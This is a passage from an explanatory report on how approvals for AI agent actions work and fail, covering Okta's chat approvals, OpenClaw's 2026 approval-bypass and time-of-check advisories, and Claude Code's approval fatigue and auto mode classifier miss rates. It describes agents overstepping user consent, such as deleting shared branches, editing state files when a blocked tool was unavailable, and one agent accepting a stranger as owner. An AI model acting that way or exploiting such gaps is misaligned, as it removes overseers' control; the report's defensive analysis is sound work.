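Okta used to apply the strictest rule to requests for its own administrator roles, which matter more than most because an Okta administrator may control how everyone else logs in. Okta's earlier guide *Securing Your Communication Tools* explains that nobody could submit or approve these requests from a chat application. Both steps required a valid Okta session, so the company's strongest login rules applied.

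Okta has since relaxed this for Slack, announcing in April 2026 that approvers could grant bundles of administrator roles there if the company's settings allowed it. According to Okta's *Configure settings for Slack*, once a company enables Slack for access requests, people can by default approve requests there, including those for administrator bundles, but can't submit them. In Teams, approvers still have to open Okta's web application for administrator roles. A company that uses Slack and never checks the setting could therefore have weaker protection for its most powerful roles than one that uses Teams.

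These defaults make some sense. Okta's earlier guide describes submission as the riskier step, and if submitting requires an Okta login, a thief who has only a colleague's Slack session can't submit a request and then approve it. But an employee could submit a request from their own account and then approve it on a colleague's unlocked laptop. Keeping administrator approvals inside Okta would prevent this unless the colleague's Okta session was open too. The approver would have to open another application, which seems a minor inconvenience for a decision that few people make often.

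Since November 2025, Okta has also periodically re-checked the web application's users against the company's login rules and made anyone who no longer meets them log in again.

### What each identity check establishes

| Check | What it establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Display name | Someone chose this name, or software displayed it | Anyone may be using the name |
| User ID | The chat platform attributes the message to this account | The account may be linked to the wrong employee, or someone else may be using it |
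| Live chat session | Someone logged in to the account earlier, and the session hasn't ended | Another person, or an agent, may be using the session now |
| Fresh company login | Someone has just presented this employee's credentials | A thief may have the credentials, or the employee may have no authority over this request |

A fresh login is worth requiring when a wrong approval would be hard to undo. Checking the user ID against an approver list is probably enough for a request to post a routine summary.

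The approver's authority needs a separate check, because people change jobs and approver lists fall out of date. In Vuppala's design, an employee asks for access to a dashboard and the designated approver agrees. Before granting access, the software checks that the employee is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over that dashboard.

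## OpenClaw: who may approve, and whether the approved command is what runs

Ash, the Discord agent that accepted a stranger as its owner, ran on OpenClaw without an approval step, although OpenClaw has one. An operator can require approval for the commands an agent wants to run, send the requests to a chat platform and name the people who may answer. Ordinary code, not the model, enforces these settings. During 2026, a long series of advisories (public notices of software flaws and their fixes) described failures in that code. Some ways of answering a request did not check the approver list. In other cases, the right person approved a command, but the files it relied on could change before it ran.

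### Approvals for a trusted operator

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, runs on its user's computer and connects the model to chat platforms including Discord, Slack, Telegram, Teams and Matrix. The user, called the operator, can also pair other machines, called nodes, with the gateway so the agent can run commands on them too. A command is a line of text that tells a computer which program to start and what input to give it.

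According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the strictest setting blocks all commands and the loosest runs them all without a prompt. The settings in between run commands on an allowlist and either refuse all others, ask a person about them, or pass them to an automatic reviewer before a person. If a command needs approval and no approval interface is available, OpenClaw refuses it unless the operator has chosen otherwise.

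By default, OpenClaw uses its loosest setting for commands run outside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes this as a deliberate choice for an assistant with one trusted user. The approval flaws below therefore matter mainly to operators who tightened the settings, and the advisories don't indicate how many did.

According to the same document, one gateway serves one person, or a team whose members trust each other, and everyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use its tools. People who might act against each other need separate gateways, preferably on separate machines. OpenClaw describes approvals within one gateway as "guardrails for operator intent". They are meant to catch commands the operator didn't want, and aren't guaranteed to stop a hostile colleague.

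An approver list may protect a team less than it expects. Suppose an OpenClaw agent joins the 30-member channel from the deployment example and the operator names two approvers. The other 28 members can't approve commands, but if they are allowed to message the agent, they can still ask it for anything its settings permit without approval. OpenClaw also keeps its approval settings in a file on the machine where the commands run. An approved command can change any file its account has permission to change, presumably including this one unless the operator has isolated the agent. OpenClaw recommends sandboxes and separate machines for strong separation.

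The trust model also limits what OpenClaw counts as a flaw. Maintainers normally close a report without action if it shows only that somebody talked the model into something. The reporter must show that an attacker bypassed a restriction in code, such as a login check, an allowlist, a sandbox or an approval. Ash's mistake would probably not qualify, because the owner's authority existed only in the model's instructions. Yet OpenClaw itself says that most failures happen this way, when somebody messages the agent and it does what they ask. The advisories therefore leave out most of the ways an agent can do harm without a broken check.

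### One decision, several routes

A person can approve or refuse a waiting OpenClaw command on the gateway's web page, in a macOS app or in a chat. In chat, they can press a button or type a command beginning with "/approve". Matrix also accepts emoji reactions, where a tick allows the waiting command once, a cross refuses it and an infinity sign allows it always.

Typing "/approve" can be as strict as pressing a button if ordinary code checks the sender's user ID. On Discord, however, OpenClaw didn't compare that ID with the approver list. OSV's *GHSA-98hh-7ghg-x6rq* (2026) reports that someone who was allowed to send the agent commands, but was not an approver, could approve a command waiting to run on the operator's machine. Even a correctly filled-in approver list gave no protection on this route. After the fix, OpenClaw checked typed approvals against the list.

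On QQ, a Chinese messaging service, OpenClaw had the opposite fault. It checked who was answering when an approval was typed, but GitLab's *GHSA-mgq6-vr84-7m2j* (2026) describes how it did not check who used the approval buttons. According to *CVE-2026-35630* (2026) in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), people who were not approvers could use the buttons to decide requests for commands and plugins, the add-ons that give an agent further abilities. An operator who tested only the typed command on QQ, or only the button on Discord, would have concluded that the approver list worked.

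OpenClaw lets an operator authorize some people to approve commands and others to approve plugin actions. NVD's *CVE-2026-32906* (2026) describes a flaw on Slack in which OpenClaw checked plugin approvals against the rule for commands, so a person trusted only with commands could also approve plugin actions. This is much less serious than letting a stranger approve actions, because the person was already trusted to approve commands.

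OpenClaw has a list of accounts that may send it commands. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-53807* (2026), when someone pressed certain buttons on Telegram, the software could mark that person as authorized before it checked the list. The entry concerns buttons that trigger commands in general and does not single out approval buttons.

OpenClaw had already repaired similar faults twice that spring. Before version 2026.3.22, it could carry out a button's action before it had finished checking the sender, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-35652* (2026). Before 2026.3.25, button presses in Telegram direct messages faced weaker checks than ordinary messages, so a person could use them to change the state of a session without pairing, the step in which the operator admits a new contact (OSV, *CVE-2026-35661*, 2026). A button press is a message from outside and needs the same checks as typed text, but developers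 may easily think of the button as part of their own interface, which only the intended person will see.

### A check that examined the wrong permissions

The flaw in the gateway's chat route is the most instructive because the gateway did check permissions when a request was decided. For programs that connect to the gateway, permission to send chat messages is separate from permission to decide approvals. A program needed the approvals permission to decide a request directly, but one with only the chat permission could send "/approve" as a chat message. The gateway then carried out the command over an internal connection with full privileges (NVD, 2026). As a result, it checked its own permissions, which were sufficient, instead of the sender's.

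GCVE's *GHSA-MQPW-46FH-299H* (2026) reports that, since the fix, the gateway requires the program that sent the message to have either the approvals permission or an administrator's permission. According to the entry, the flaw mainly affected shared installations where different programs were deliberately given different permissions. On a single-user gateway, the same person usually holds all of them.

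The fault came back in another form that May. The February repair covered messages that the gateway recognized as coming from its own connected programs. GitLab's *GHSA-hw9r-h9mr-4jff* (2026) describes a case where such a message could inherit the route of an outside chat platform. The gateway then judged it by the rules for outside platforms, although the sender still lacked the approvals permission. The repaired check was probably sound, but the gateway didn't apply it because it had misclassified the message.

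The table sets the flaws out by publication date.

| Route | Published in 2026 | Fixed in version | Severity | Check that OpenClaw had | Check that was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway chat message | 17 February | 2026.2.2 | 7.2, high | Direct decisions needed the approvals permission | The sender's own permission, when "/approve" arrived as chat |
| Discord typed command | 31 March | 2026.3.28 | 8.8, high | Permission to send commands | The approver list |
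| Slack plugin approval | 29 May | 2026.5.12 | 2.3, low | The rule for command approvers | The rule for plugin approvers |
| QQ button | 29 May | 2026.5.18 | 8.0, high | Typed approvals checked the approver | The same check on buttons |
| Gateway chat message, second flaw | 29 May | 2026.5.18 | 8.7, high | The permission check added in February | The same check on messages with an inherited route |
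| Telegram button | 11 June | 2026.5.6 | 8.6, high | A list of permitted senders | Consulting the list before marking the sender as authorized |

Each flaw affects all releases before the fixed one, although OSV lists 2026.3.24 as the last release affected by the Discord flaw. The severity scores use a standard scale from 0 to 10. GitLab is the source for the first gateway flaw (*GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h*, 2026), the QQ flaw and the Telegram flaw (*GHSA-w5ww-7chg-mxcq*, 2026). OSV is the source for the Discord flaw, the Slack flaw (*CVE-2026-32906*, 2026) and the second gateway flaw (*CVE-2026-35674*, 2026). The entries use two versions of the scale, so small differences between scores mean little. NVD lists the Telegram flaw at 7.7 under the newer version.

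A score estimates how much damage a flaw could allow. None of these entries reports an actual attack, and they aren't evidence of how common such flaws are in other agents. OpenClaw's code is public and many people examine it, so it may have more published flaws than a closed product with the same number of mistakes.

### One rule, enforced separately

Operators could specify who may approve, and OpenClaw had code to enforce the rule, but each approval route enforced it separately. When a developer adds a platform, or adds buttons where there was only a typed command, the developer has to add the check again. If it is left out, nothing visibly breaks, because the real approver's click still works, as it did for n8n users who left the approver list empty. The March repair, whose title mentions only typed approvals on Discord, dealt with one route, and the QQ entry appeared two months later.

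As with n8n's September flaw, the sturdier design puts the check in the one function that records decisions from every route. The gateway flaw shows that this works only if each route passes on the identity and permissions of whoever actually answered. Each route must also pass on the type of request, or the function may apply a valid rule to the wrong decision, as in the Slack flaw.

Testing would have to cover each route too. Using an account that isn't on the approver list, a tester can try to approve a harmless request by button, by typed command and by every other route, and check after each attempt that the request is still waiting. That would probably have exposed the flaws on Discord and QQ. The Slack flaw needs a more specific test, with an account that is allowed to approve commands but not plugins.

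### Allowlists that matched the wrong identifier

Even a route that consults the list can fail if the list contains the wrong kind of identifier. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-28480*, OpenClaw's Telegram allowlist accepted usernames as well as numeric IDs before version 2026.2.14. The owner of a Telegram username, the part after the @ sign, can give it up and somebody else can then take it, so an unchanged allowlist entry could admit a different person. OSV's *GHSA-mj5r-hh7j-4gxf* (2026), published on 18 February, rates the flaw as medium severity. The allowlist decided who could talk to the agent, so a stranger who got past it would not automatically have become an approver. The mistake is still close to the one Ash made when it trusted a display name.

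A related flaw affected the list of people allowed to send commands. OSV's *GHSA-2ch6-x3g4-7759* (2026) reports that OpenClaw could accept a conversation's identifier where it should have required a person's. A conversation's identifier doesn't show which member typed the command. The entry, dated 3 March, gives the flaw a severity score of 7.1.

OpenClaw now allows name matching on Discord, Slack, Google Chat and Teams only if the operator turns on a setting called "dangerouslyAllowNameMatching", a name that makes the risk hard to miss.

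Checking a sender's numeric ID also fails if an attacker can forge the message that carries it. GitLab lists a flaw in which OpenClaw accepted Telegram deliveries at a web address even if the operator had not set Telegram's optional secret token. A forged delivery could then contain any sender ID, including one on the allowlist. OpenClaw does not use this delivery method by default.

### What an approved command leaves open

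Even if the click is genuine, the account is on the right list and the approver has read the command, the approver may not have seen everything that will run. In OpenClaw the command might be `sh ./deploy.sh`, which uses the program `sh` to run the script `deploy.sh` in the current folder. A script is a file of further commands, and the line the approver sees may not show them.

The command refers to a program, a file and a folder, and approving its text doesn't prevent any of them from changing. Someone could edit the script, the computer could find a different program under the same short name, or the folder path could lead to a different folder. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because software checks something and then uses it later. The gap is often a fraction of a second, but with an approval in chat it can last for hours, and the agent that made the request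 may be able to write to the folder the whole time.

Early in 2026 OpenClaw's approvals left each of these open:

- **The program.** Commands usually name a program without its location, and the computer searches a list of folders for it. OpenClaw recorded the name but not which program the name led to. If the search gave another result after approval, a different program could run. GitLab's *GHSA-q399-23r3-hfx4* (2026), published on 2 March, scores this 7.5 and gives 2026.3.1 as the fixed version.
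- **The folder.** A folder's path can contain a symbolic link, a kind of shortcut that someone can later point elsewhere. OpenClaw did not fix the link's destination at approval. GitLab's *GHSA-mwcg-wfq3-4gjc* (2026), from 3 March, also scores 7.5, and the repair came in 2026.2.25.
- **The script.** The approved command could stay exactly the same while the contents of the script changed. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), from 12 March, scores this 6.3 and affects all versions before 2026.3.8.

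Another flaw required no change after approval, because the approver saw one command and OpenClaw ran another. OpenClaw tidied the spacing of the original command to build the text that it displayed and recorded as approved, but then executed the original. In some cases the two versions named different programs. GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026) scores this flaw 8.8, higher than the flaws in which something had to change after approval. OpenClaw's macOS app had a cruder version of the problem. When a link on a web page or elsewhere triggered a request to the agent, the app's confirmation dialog displayed only the first 240 characters of the message, but pressing "Run" sent all of it.

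### What OpenClaw now records and compares

OpenClaw's repairs replace approval of a text with approval of a stored plan. For a command on a node, it works roughly like this:

1. Before it asks anyone, OpenClaw prepares a plan. The plan contains the exact program name and arguments, the folder's real location and, where they apply, the full path of the program and any environment variables (settings that the program will read when it starts).
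2. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw also records the state of the script file. If it can't identify exactly one file to record, it refuses to create a request that could lead to an approved run.
3. It stores the plan with the approval request.
4. After approval, it sends the stored plan to the node. If the caller has changed the command, the folder, the agent or the session in the meantime, the gateway rejects the run as a mismatch.
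5. Before execution, it compares the script file with the recorded state and refuses to run it if the file has changed.

Storing the plan and running from it protects against the agent's own edits as well as deliberate tampering. An agent may keep working while it waits, and its later edits to the script could otherwise run under the earlier approval. The approver would have no reason to suspect this, since the command's name would be the same.

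Sabic's deployment sample also performs the fourth step when it passes the stored version number to the deploy function. OpenClaw goes further and records what the stored text refers to.

### A digest

To detect changes to a file, software can save a complete copy or a much smaller cryptographic digest for later comparison. A digest is the output of a hash function such as SHA-256, which Slack's request signature uses. The advisories call OpenClaw's record of a file a "snapshot" and don't specify whether it is a digest, a copy or something else.

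For example, take a file that contains only the word "hello", without even a line break after it. Here are the first 16 of the 64 characters in its SHA-256 digest, followed by those of the same file with a capital H:

`hello → 2cf24dba5fb0a30e`

`Hello → 185f8db32271fe25`

The software computes the file's digest when it creates the approval request and stores it with the plan. When the approval arrives, it computes the digest again. If the two match, the file's contents haven't changed since the request. The digest function is designed so that nobody should be able to construct a second file with the same digest.

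A digest has no secret key, unlike Slack's signature, so anyone can compute one. The software therefore has to store the digest where the agent can't change it. Otherwise somebody could replace both the script and the digest, and the comparison would succeed. If the software checks the file and then opens it again to run it, the file could change in between, so it is safer to run the same copy that the software checked.

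The comparison covers only what the software puts into the hash. Another OpenClaw flaw, in the code that manages sandboxes, shows how this can go wrong. OpenClaw decided whether to reuse a sandbox by comparing hashes of its settings, but it sorted some lists before hashing them, even though their order affected how the sandbox worked. Two different configurations could therefore produce the same hash, and OpenClaw could keep using an outdated sandbox.

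Digests would also help with the deployment from the first example, where the approval covered only the label "v1.2.3". If the approval also covered a digest of the packaged code, moving the label to different code would cause a mismatch and stop the deployment. The card would still need the label and a readable description, because people can't tell digests apart at a glance. Ordinary code would have to look up the digest, since an agent could pair a familiar label with the digest of something else.

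A digest doesn't show that anyone read the file, either. An approver who sees only `sh ./deploy.sh` has approved whatever the script contained when OpenClaw recorded the digest. Unless the request displays the contents or links to them, the approver may authorize code they have never seen.

### Why one fix became three

OpenClaw took several attempts to fix the script flaw. On 7 March it began to record shell scripts and scripts run by a small set of interpreters, the programs that read and run scripts. A day later, a maintainer found in review that OpenClaw still did not record scripts run with Bun or Deno, two programs that run JavaScript. A second fix covered those on 9 March.

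Four days later, the OSV advisory *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* (2026) reported gaps involving two more script runners, tsx and jiti. The advisory attributes the gaps to OpenClaw's use of a fixed list of recognized script runners. If a command used any other program, OpenClaw recorded no file and skipped the final comparison because it had nothing to compare. Adding tsx and jiti to the list would have left the same gap for the next new tool.

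Since version 2026.3.11, OpenClaw by default refuses to run an approved command that uses an interpreter or similar program unless it can tie the approval to exactly one file. Programmers call this failing closed, and n8n's Slack buttons do the same when the signing secret is missing. OpenClaw will therefore refuse some harmless commands because it can't identify their files. An operator who often runs into this may be tempted to return to running everything without approval, which is worse than an imperfect check.

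An attempt to harden approvals also introduced a flaw. GitLab's *GHSA-h3rm-6x7g-882f* (2026) reports that, as part of this protection, OpenClaw 2026.3.1 rewrote certain commands before running them, which could change what they did. An approver might have allowed a command that only printed a word, and the computer could have run a local script instead. If a command changes at all between approval and execution, even for a good reason, the approver has not seen the exact command that runs.

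OpenClaw describes the current file check as "best-effort". The check records one file, but a script can load others or fetch code from the internet. An optional strict mode requires approval whenever a command includes program code in the command line itself, even if the operator has already allowlisted that interpreter. For stronger protection, OpenClaw again points to sandboxes and isolated machines, which limit what a command can do even if it isn't the one the approver intended.

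The link between the approved command and what runs is weakest when someone chooses "allow always" (the infinity sign on Matrix). That answer can add an entry to the allowlist, and matching commands then run without a new request. An entry identifies the program and may restrict its arguments, but the documented fields include no record of a script's contents, so a script approved this way could presumably change between runs without another prompt. An operator can set OpenClaw to ask about every command, even those previously given "allow always", but people then have to answer requests for many harmless commands too.

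## Claude Code: what a 93% acceptance rate shows

Until August 2026, users of Claude Code also had to answer many approval requests for harmless commands unless they changed the settings. Claude Code is a programming agent from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It usually runs in a terminal, a window for typed commands on the programmer's computer, and by default it asked there for permission before editing files or running commands.

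Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Five months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave the figure as 97% without explaining the rise. Anthropic interprets such rates as approval fatigue. Its *How we contain Claude across products* reports that fatigue appeared within weeks and that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them.

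That may be true, but the percentage can't show it. A careful reviewer also accepts nearly everything if nearly everything is harmless.

### An average of two rates

An acceptance rate is a weighted average. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, a the share of harmless requests that people accept, and b the share of harmful requests that people accept:

`acceptance rate = (1 − h) × a + h × b`

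Safety depends mostly on b, and the overall acceptance rate is very weak evidence about it. Suppose a careful reviewer answers 100 requests, of which 7 are harmful, and refuses only those 7. A careless reviewer also answers 100 requests, of which one is harmful, but accepts that one and refuses 7 harmless ones, perhaps because a different approach seemed better. Both have an acceptance rate of 93%.

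The rarer harmful requests are, the less the acceptance rate shows about whether reviewers catch them. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, catching every harmful request instead of none lowers the acceptance rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. The rise from 93% to 97% is 40 times as large. It may have happened because people became less careful, or because newer models made fewer requests that users disliked.

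Anthropic hasn't published h, the share of requests a careful person would accept, for Claude Code. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, gives a rough idea of what it might be. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that answers Codex's requests in place of the user. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review and the reviewing agent refused 7. If its judgement was about right, a careful person would have accepted 99% of those requests, and Claude Code's users, who accept 93%, look rather strict by comparison. The comparison is loose because the two products ask about different actions, but it shows that 93% isn't high in itself.

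Anthropic's August article reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people examine plans more closely. That may well be true, but users can also reject a safe plan because they want to change it, for example if it solves the wrong problem.

### Planting a dangerous request

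Measuring b requires knowing which requests are harmful, and the simplest way to know is to plant them. For the August article, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

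Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, so b is about 86%. Auto mode, the automatic check that Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Both the tester and auto mode stopped 137 commands, auto mode alone stopped 800, the tester alone stopped 6, and neither stopped the remaining 110. Having these testers check auto mode's decisions would have caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed.

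This is much better evidence than the acceptance rate that people approve dangerous commands, but it gives less support to fatigue as the main reason. The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, although testers who reach 50 requests may also be the ones who click fastest, which could explain part of the fall. More than 80% approved the dangerous command even early in the session, before fatigue from that session could have had much effect. They may have brought a habit of approving from their everyday work, which would be habituation, a weakening response to something repeated. Or they may not have understood the command, or not cared what happened to a test machine.

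The last possibility is a limitation, because programmers have more reason to read a request when their own files are at stake. The study may therefore underestimate how often they catch harmful requests. But it may also overestimate it, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous and a harmful request in real work may look routine.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result. The day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. But he pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks through planted instructions.

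### Users who switch the requests off

The 93% covers only the requests that somebody answered, and many users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in some sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, by Anthropic's figures, new users do this in about 20% of their sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share is above 40%.

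Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps against 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to users switching from checking every step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. This can work for code, because version control keeps a history of changes, so a programmer can undo a bad edit. Watching is little help against a command that deletes a database in a second. Anthropic also warns that drift becomes harder to notice as agents write more ambitious commands.

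Other users keep the requests but write "allow rules", which let matching commands run without a request. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active terminal users had written such a rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% of the rules allowed any command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests bypassed altogether. Trębacz and colleagues found similarly broad rules inside OpenAI, including one that always allowed Codex to launch another Codex with its checks turned off.

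Both habits probably lower the measured acceptance rate. People who would approve everything are no longer counted once they turn the requests off, and allow rules remove routine commands that almost everyone would accept. So the 93% probably understates how much people let their agents do.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who had heard of incidents had 2.76 times the odds of approving without close review, after adjusting for how much they used agents, though the size of the difference is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78). The 65 developers working where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational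 harm also reported less careful approval than the others for six of seven types of action. These habits are self-reported, and the survey doesn't show why the groups differ.

Reports of actual damage also often involve automatic approval. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents misusing access to files, 97 of them about Claude Code. ("YOLO mode" is a common nickname for running an agent without approval requests.) They classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm. Of the cases where they could tell whether the damage was reversible, 40% were not fully recoverable.

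User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't give enough information for a sound decision. At least six reports involved both. One uninformative request was to run `python3 setup.py`, which didn't show what the script contained, as with `sh ./deploy.sh` in OpenClaw.

In most of these 105 cases, then, the user had arranged not to see approval requests, so the problem wasn't a lapse in reading one. Zhong and colleagues argue that excessive and uninformative requests drive people to do this. Their reports fit that explanation but can't establish how often it happens, because people post online when an agent wipes a drive and hardly ever when a request stopped it from doing so. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports and faults in the agent software to 218, with a lot of overlap.

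### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most approval requests with an automatic check. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now describes it as the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. It is mainly meant to catch honest mistakes and what Anthropic calls overeager actions, in which the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would allow. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the code), and it starts deleting branches on the shared server.

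An action can pass through up to three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run immediately. So do actions that match the user's own allow rules, except for very broad rules, which auto mode sets aside.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model whose only task is to allow or block the action. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

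The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block when in doubt, and most actions pass. If it flags an action, it reviews the same material, this time reasoning step by step, and the second answer determines whether the action is blocked. The first stage is fast and uses little enough compute to run on every action, and the second removes most of the first stage's false alarms.

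Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't argue to the classifier that the user has already agreed to something, and hostile text on a web page the agent has read doesn't reach the classifier directly. A separate check scans tool results for planted instructions before the agent receives them.

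When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. A few actions need a person's approval in every mode, such as those covered by the user's explicit "ask" rules.

The classifier is a model that decides whether another model has permission, so it has to interpret, much as an agent has to interpret a typed "yes". It is stricter because it is separate from the agent and can't read the agent's arguments, but its most common errors are still errors of interpretation.

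### What auto mode blocks and misses

Anthropic published three tests of the classifier in March. The table converts its percentages into counts.

| Test | Actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 850 blocked | 40 blocked (0.4%) |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 3 or 4 missed | 9 missed (17%) |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 18 missed | 57 missed (5.7%) |

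The second stage makes auto mode far less annoying, but it lets through more of the dangerous actions. Blocking the 40 ordinary actions does little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task.

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", but it is based on only nine misses in 52 actions. A standard 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Each of the 52 actions was either refused by an employee at the time or flagged by somebody afterwards, so the test leaves out similar actions that nobody noticed.

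If dangerous actions are rare, most of the actions that even a good classifier blocks will be harmless. Suppose 10 in 10,000 actions are overeager. At these rates, auto mode would block about 8 of them and let 2 run, and it would also block 40 harmless actions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed set of code changes), the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. This is a failure of binding, because the user had approved something, but not that action. Anthropic tried to correct it by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

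The following month, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the acceptable risk was not. The agent made 253 changes, and auto mode let through 81% of those that should not have run. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to a very different workload. Their tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the 81% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

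Of the 253 changes, 93 were second-tier edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never checks. When the expected command-line tool was unavailable, agents got the same effect by editing the files that recorded a system's state. As with OpenClaw's typed approvals and buttons, a check on one route did not cover the other. Among the 160 changes it did check, the classifier still missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

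Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. To test it, Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. The test covered only deliberate attacks, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17% miss rate for overeager actions.

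Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as the result for planted commands, but the comparison covers only flagged sessions, and a model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

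### A limited supply of attention

If people approve most dangerous commands anyway, asking them less often costs little safety, and it may even add some. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model of this. A guard program decides which of an agent's actions to send to a reviewer, who catches every dangerous one until the number of requests passes a fixed capacity, and then gets steadily worse:

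`reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, requests so far − capacity))`

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer's catch rate for dangerous actions falls to half by the 50th request and to a fifth from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The guard did best when it sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer. At that share, 42% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 57% when it sent all of them. With a capacity of 50, the best share to send was 72%.

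The result is partly built into the model's assumptions. If each request beyond a certain number makes the reviewer worse at reviewing, asking more will normally do harm at some point. Turan acknowledges this and ran no study with people.

In a related test, which also had no human reviewers, three language models played a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly compliance-minded reviewer and judged the same 125 actions. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one 45. Some of that disagreement comes from the assigned roles, but human colleagues also differ in how much risk they accept. So h, the share of harmful requests, depends partly on who labels the requests.

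Turan's model seems too optimistic about fresh reviewers. In the model they catch everything, but Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of planted commands early in a session. If real approvers are like those testers, sending them fewer requests would at best raise the catch rate from 5% to 17%. Raising it further would require requests that are easier to understand or approvers who care more about the outcome.

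Still, software can spare reviewers the requests that don't need their attention. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox, which allows changes inside the workspace and blocks network access by default, cut permission requests by 84%. Suppose 2 of 1,000 requests are harmful and the sandbox removes 840 harmless ones. The reviewer then has 160 to read, and the share of harmful ones rises from 0.2% to 1.25%.

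Another approach is to review an agent's changes at the end. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back the changes until the user accepts them, and asks in advance only about sensitive access, such as reading a secret key. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the changes in the other 3 were still waiting for the user's decision. This works well for files, but the file system can't hold back a payment or an email, so those still need approval first.

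People can also grant standing permissions, which approve future actions of the same kind, such as Claude Code's allow rules and OpenClaw's "allow always". *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accepts them for routine operations but notes that the human judgement then happens when the permission is granted. AWS advises limiting each permission to a specific command, form of input or resource, recording it, and making it revocable. It says riskier operations should require periodic reconfirmation or be ineligible for standing permissions. It also rules out wildcard permissions, which cover every operation of a type whatever its inputs, so a large share of Claude Code's allow rules do not meet its standard.

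A good standing permission for the deployment agent might let it deploy one service to the test system without asking. Every deployment to the live system would still need a person's approval.

AWS and Anthropic disagree about how to decide which requests reach a person. AWS wants fixed rules to make the final decision, because hostile text could cause a language model to rate a dangerous action as low-risk. Anthropic keeps much of that text away from its classifier, but a language model still makes the decision. Fixed rules are easier to predict, while a model can take account of what the user asked for. For actions that are both rare and hard to undo, fixed rules seem the better choice, since a few unnecessary requests do little harm.

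Similarly, Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to production systems themselves. But these reviewers may be as inattentive as the testers, so human review works only if such requests are rare enough to stand out.

### Terminals and shared channels

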